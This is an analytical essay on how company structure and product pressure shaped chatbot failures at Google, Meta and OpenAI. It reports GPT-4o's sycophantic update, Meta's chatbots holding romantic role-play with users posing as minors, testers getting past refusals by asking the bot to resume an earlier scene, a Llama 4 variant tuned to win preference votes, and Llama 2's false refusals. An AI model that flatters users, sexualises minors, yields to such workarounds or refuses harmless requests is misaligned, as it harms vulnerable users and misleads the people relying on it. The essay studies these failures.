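When the feature launched, Google's app team, model builders and responsible AI researchers worked in three separate organizations, and the company had split up its release review team only weeks before. Closer cooperation might have helped, but a simple test would have caught the problem. Röttger and colleagues had already tested chatbots on harmless and harmful questions that sound alike. A similar test for pictures would combine requests where variety is welcome with requests where historical fact or the user's instructions determine who should appear. Someone on any of these teams could have written it in an afternoon. Perhaps nobody did, or perhaps somebody did and couldn't delay the launch. The failure would point to a lack of authority only in the second case.

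Google's management treated the failure as partly organizational. In a note to staff that NPR reviewed, Sundar Pichai called the app's biased responses "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, better launch processes, and more evaluation and red teaming, according to Michigan Public (2024). Google moved its responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind that April, which may have been one of the structural changes he promised.

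### The Llama 4 that Meta entered in a ranking

LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores on the Elo scale from chess, where a model with 100 points more than its opponent should win about 64% of the time. Engineers use essentially the same formula for reward models, which score single answers instead of whole chatbots. A company that tunes a model to win these votes is training it on the preferences of whoever visits the site.

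When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", according to a passage quoted in the newsletter thezvi. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Developers could download only a different version, which LMArena ranked 32nd.

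LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The experimental model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Users soon noticed that the released model wrote differently. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its policies to prevent similar confusion.

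In Meta's defense, it had labeled the model experimental, and LMArena did not specifically forbid customized versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimized for chat.

Luck may have contributed to the high score. According to a comment in thezvi, Meta probably entered at least seven variants, and a company that tests several can advertise the best result. If seven variants were equally good and chance shifted each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 14 points too high on average. That might move a model up a few places, but probably not thirty, so most of the difference likely came from the tuning.

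The cheerful style matters for safety because voters, like paid raters, can reward it even when the answer is wrong. The episode shows that Meta tuned a model to please voters and used the result for publicity. It is poor evidence that the released Llama 4 had worse safety training, because the version Meta gave the public was worse at winning votes.

It isn't publicly known who tuned the variant or whether safety staff were involved. Safety staff would have had little reason to block a model that Meta used only on a voting site, and the main fault was how Meta presented the score. A research lab that wanted to top the ranking would have faced the same temptation. The most direct remedy was a stricter rule at LMArena, which would have worked however Meta organized its staff.

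### Meta's rules for chatbots and minors

Reporters and a state attorney general obtained internal messages and documents about Meta's chatbot rules, so the evidence about who wanted what is much better.

Meta's chatbot was cautious at first. At the hacker conference Defcon in 2023, contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave, and Meta's was much harder to provoke than its rivals but also more boring, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset because the team was playing it too safe. Meta loosened the limits and exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. People familiar with the decision told the newspaper that the aim was to make the bots as engaging as possible.

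Meta's generative AI product staff had tried to steer people towards vacation planning and homework help, but most users of the company's AI characters wanted companionship. Employees recalled Zuckerberg saying, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this". A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

Meta's safety staff objected in writing, according to documents that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit against the company. Reuters described the documents in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), republished by DZRH News. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not believe it was "advisable or defensible" to let adults have romantic chatbots that posed as minors. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick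 Clegg, then head of global policy, asked whether Meta really wanted its chatbots to be known for sexual interactions with teenagers.

According to the same documents, Zuckerberg supported some restrictions and resisted others. One message from February 2024 says he thought Meta should block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and stop adults from having romances with underage characters. A summary of a meeting that month says he wanted the policy to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations. In March, an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision".

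Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing, and the attorney general chose them to support a lawsuit. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking and said that even these documents show Zuckerberg opposing the worst uses. If he did oppose them, his staff did not fully carry out his wishes. When The Wall Street Journal tested the bots a year later, adults could still have romantic role-play with characters who described themselves as high school students.

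Meta's written chatbot rules became public in August 2025, when Reuters obtained a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Global News republished the story as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

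Staff and contractors used the document to decide which behavior was acceptable when they built and trained the company's generative AI products. It was therefore likely to affect training, even though it stated that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A rule that permits a chatbot to flirt with children doesn't by itself teach it to do so, but raters who follow the rule won't mark such answers as violations, so the training data will contain less to discourage them. A model that engineers have also tuned to be engaging may then go further than the people who wrote the rule intended.

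After Reuters asked about the standards, Meta removed the passages that allowed romantic role-play with children. Spokesman Andy Stone said the passages were erroneous and contradicted company policy, and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters flagged. The standards also let a chatbot write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and make up false stories about living people if it added a disclaimer. Meta declined to release the updated version.

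The problem was partly bad rules, but Meta's chatbots also broke the rules they had. A Meta employee wrote in an internal note that red teamers could get inappropriate content within a few prompts, even after telling the chatbot they were 13. In hundreds of test conversations run by The Wall Street Journal, Meta AI often refused or suggested something innocent, such as building a snowman. Testers could regularly get around this by asking it to return to the earlier scene. Meta called these tests manipulative and unrepresentative, but changed its products after seeing the results.

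Meta has since changed its written rules and who can use the chatbots. Contractors also received revised guidelines for training the chatbots, according to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*, which cites Business Insider.

| Date | Change | Kind of control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Zuckerberg approves barring registered teenagers from user-made chatbots | Access | The Wall Street Journal |
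| Early 2025 | Registered teenagers get a version of Meta AI that refuses to go beyond kissing | Training, system prompt or filter; not specified | The Wall Street Journal |
| August 2025 | Meta removes the passages on romantic conversations with children | Written policy | Global News |
| After August 2025 | Contractors get revised guidelines | Policy applied in training | Engadget |
| January 2026 | Meta removes teenagers' access to AI companions until it has a new version | Access | DZRH News |

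The staff who objected worked on child safety, policy and abuse prevention. The documents Reuters described do not show what safety researchers inside GenAI thought, although most of the remaining members of Meta's Responsible AI team had been due to move there weeks before Sinha wrote his message.

The objectors would probably have lost wherever they worked in the company. When people outside GenAI opposed the plan, GenAI's leaders answered that Zuckerberg had decided. Researchers inside GenAI would have heard the same answer sooner. Review outside GenAI didn't stop the plan either, because the lawyers and the chief ethicist had approved the rules. Persuasion eventually worked when staff enlisted more senior executives and Zuckerberg approved the ban on user-made bots for teenagers. But stopping the plan in early 2024 would have required someone with authority that Zuckerberg could not override.

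The First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) orders Meta to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots. It also bars adults from using the chatbots to simulate such interactions with a minor. The judge noted that Meta expressed "exasperated surprise" that teenagers misused its chatbots, even though it had given a lot of evidence about teenagers evading its safety tools. He thought such misuse could reasonably be expected. According to Huamani and Schuettler's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), the order covers only New Mexico, sets no deadline for introducing the measures, and faces an appeal from Meta. Meta can choose whether to comply through training, filters or other means.

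### OpenAI's over-flattering update

OpenAI had a similar problem, though it had not merged two laboratories or moved its language models into a new product group. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

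OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually specific about how the company trained a sycophantic model update. OpenAI combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

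A small invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a bad business plan. The main signal gives a frank answer 0.80 and a flattering one 0.50, while the users' ratings predict 0.40 for the frank answer and 0.90 for the flattering one. The final reward is a weighted average:

| Weight on users' ratings | Reward for frank answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
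| 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The main signal still favors frankness in every row, but at 50% it no longer decides the outcome. OpenAI did not publish its own weights, and it suspected that other changes, including some to the chatbot's memory of past conversations, also contributed.

OpenAI's review also failed. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. No launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI's research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, was not yet part of the launch process. The company gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such behavior problems as a reason to block a launch.

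OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the harm quickly, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the earlier model. It also promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change its training methods.

The OpenAI case shows that the incentive to please users can distort training even at a company that didn't go through Google's or Meta's reorganizations. The same incentive produced Meta's Llama 4 variant, but OpenAI released its model to the public. A different structure might have helped OpenAI a little if the researchers who studied emotional reliance had written a launch test. Even then, someone would have had to give a bad result on that test more weight than a good result with users.

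### Signs of improvement

Product pressure can also make a chatbot better. People dislike a chatbot that won't tell them how to kill weeds, so Meta had a commercial reason to fix Llama 2's false refusals. The same product group that had trained Llama 2 to be too cautious set out to correct this in Llama 3.

Google DeepMind found in 2026 that the later stages of training barely changed Gemini's safety, which also counts against the idea that product pressure made its models less safe. If reinforcement learning had sacrificed safety to please users, the finished models should have done clearly worse than the versions without it. But both kinds of model were trained on the same fine-tuning examples, so the finding can't rule out that commercial aims had already influenced those examples.

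Meta has also tested how chatbots respond to minors in crisis. According to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI*, Meta sent competitors' chatbots thousands of prompts written as if by minors, without the companies' knowledge. Character.AI said the tests broke its terms of service. Meta can use such tests as a benchmark for its own chatbots, but they don't show that Meta's would do better.

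The First Judicial District Court of New Mexico found that Meta significantly improved its protections for adolescents during the lawsuit, and the threat of a large judgment is an obvious reason for the timing. The finding is about Meta's platforms generally. Companies tend to change their rules and test questions between models, so it is hard to say how much safer either company's chatbots have become without the same independent test of every major version since 2022.

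### What a few public failures can prove

Public failures are a biased sample because journalists report incidents such as a chatbot flirting with a child, but not the problems that safety researchers fixed before launch. A company would still be in the news for a serious failure even if its safety staff had prevented most others.

Moving chatbots from research demonstrations to mass-market products would also expose the public to far more failures, even if the training were as safe as before, because more users means more messages. Suppose a chatbot gives one outrageous answer in every million messages. At that rate, the largest version of BlenderBot 3, which wrote 9,197 messages in an early trial, would have had less than a 1% chance of giving one during the trial. A product that writes a hundred million messages would give about a hundred.

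Among many other changes in the same period, Google and Meta made their models more capable and added pictures, voices and invented characters, each of which could fail in new ways. Research organizations also had embarrassing failures. Meta withdrew the demonstration of Galactica, its model for scientific writing, three months before it created its GenAI group.

Meta's organizational structure can't by itself explain the change in its chatbots' behavior. GenAI was a product group in 2023, when its chat model refused harmless requests, and it was still one in 2024, when safety staff objected to romantic chatbots. The reported change was in what the chief executive wanted. This supports the conclusion that a product group can quickly carry out what an executive wants, and that the people who objected at Meta could not stop it, but not the broader claim that product groups train worse chatbots.

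Meta could test even this conclusion by asking the versions of its chatbot from before and after the 2023 loosening the same questions, first with the system prompts and filters removed, then with them restored one at a time. The results would show how much of the change came from training and how much from those controls.
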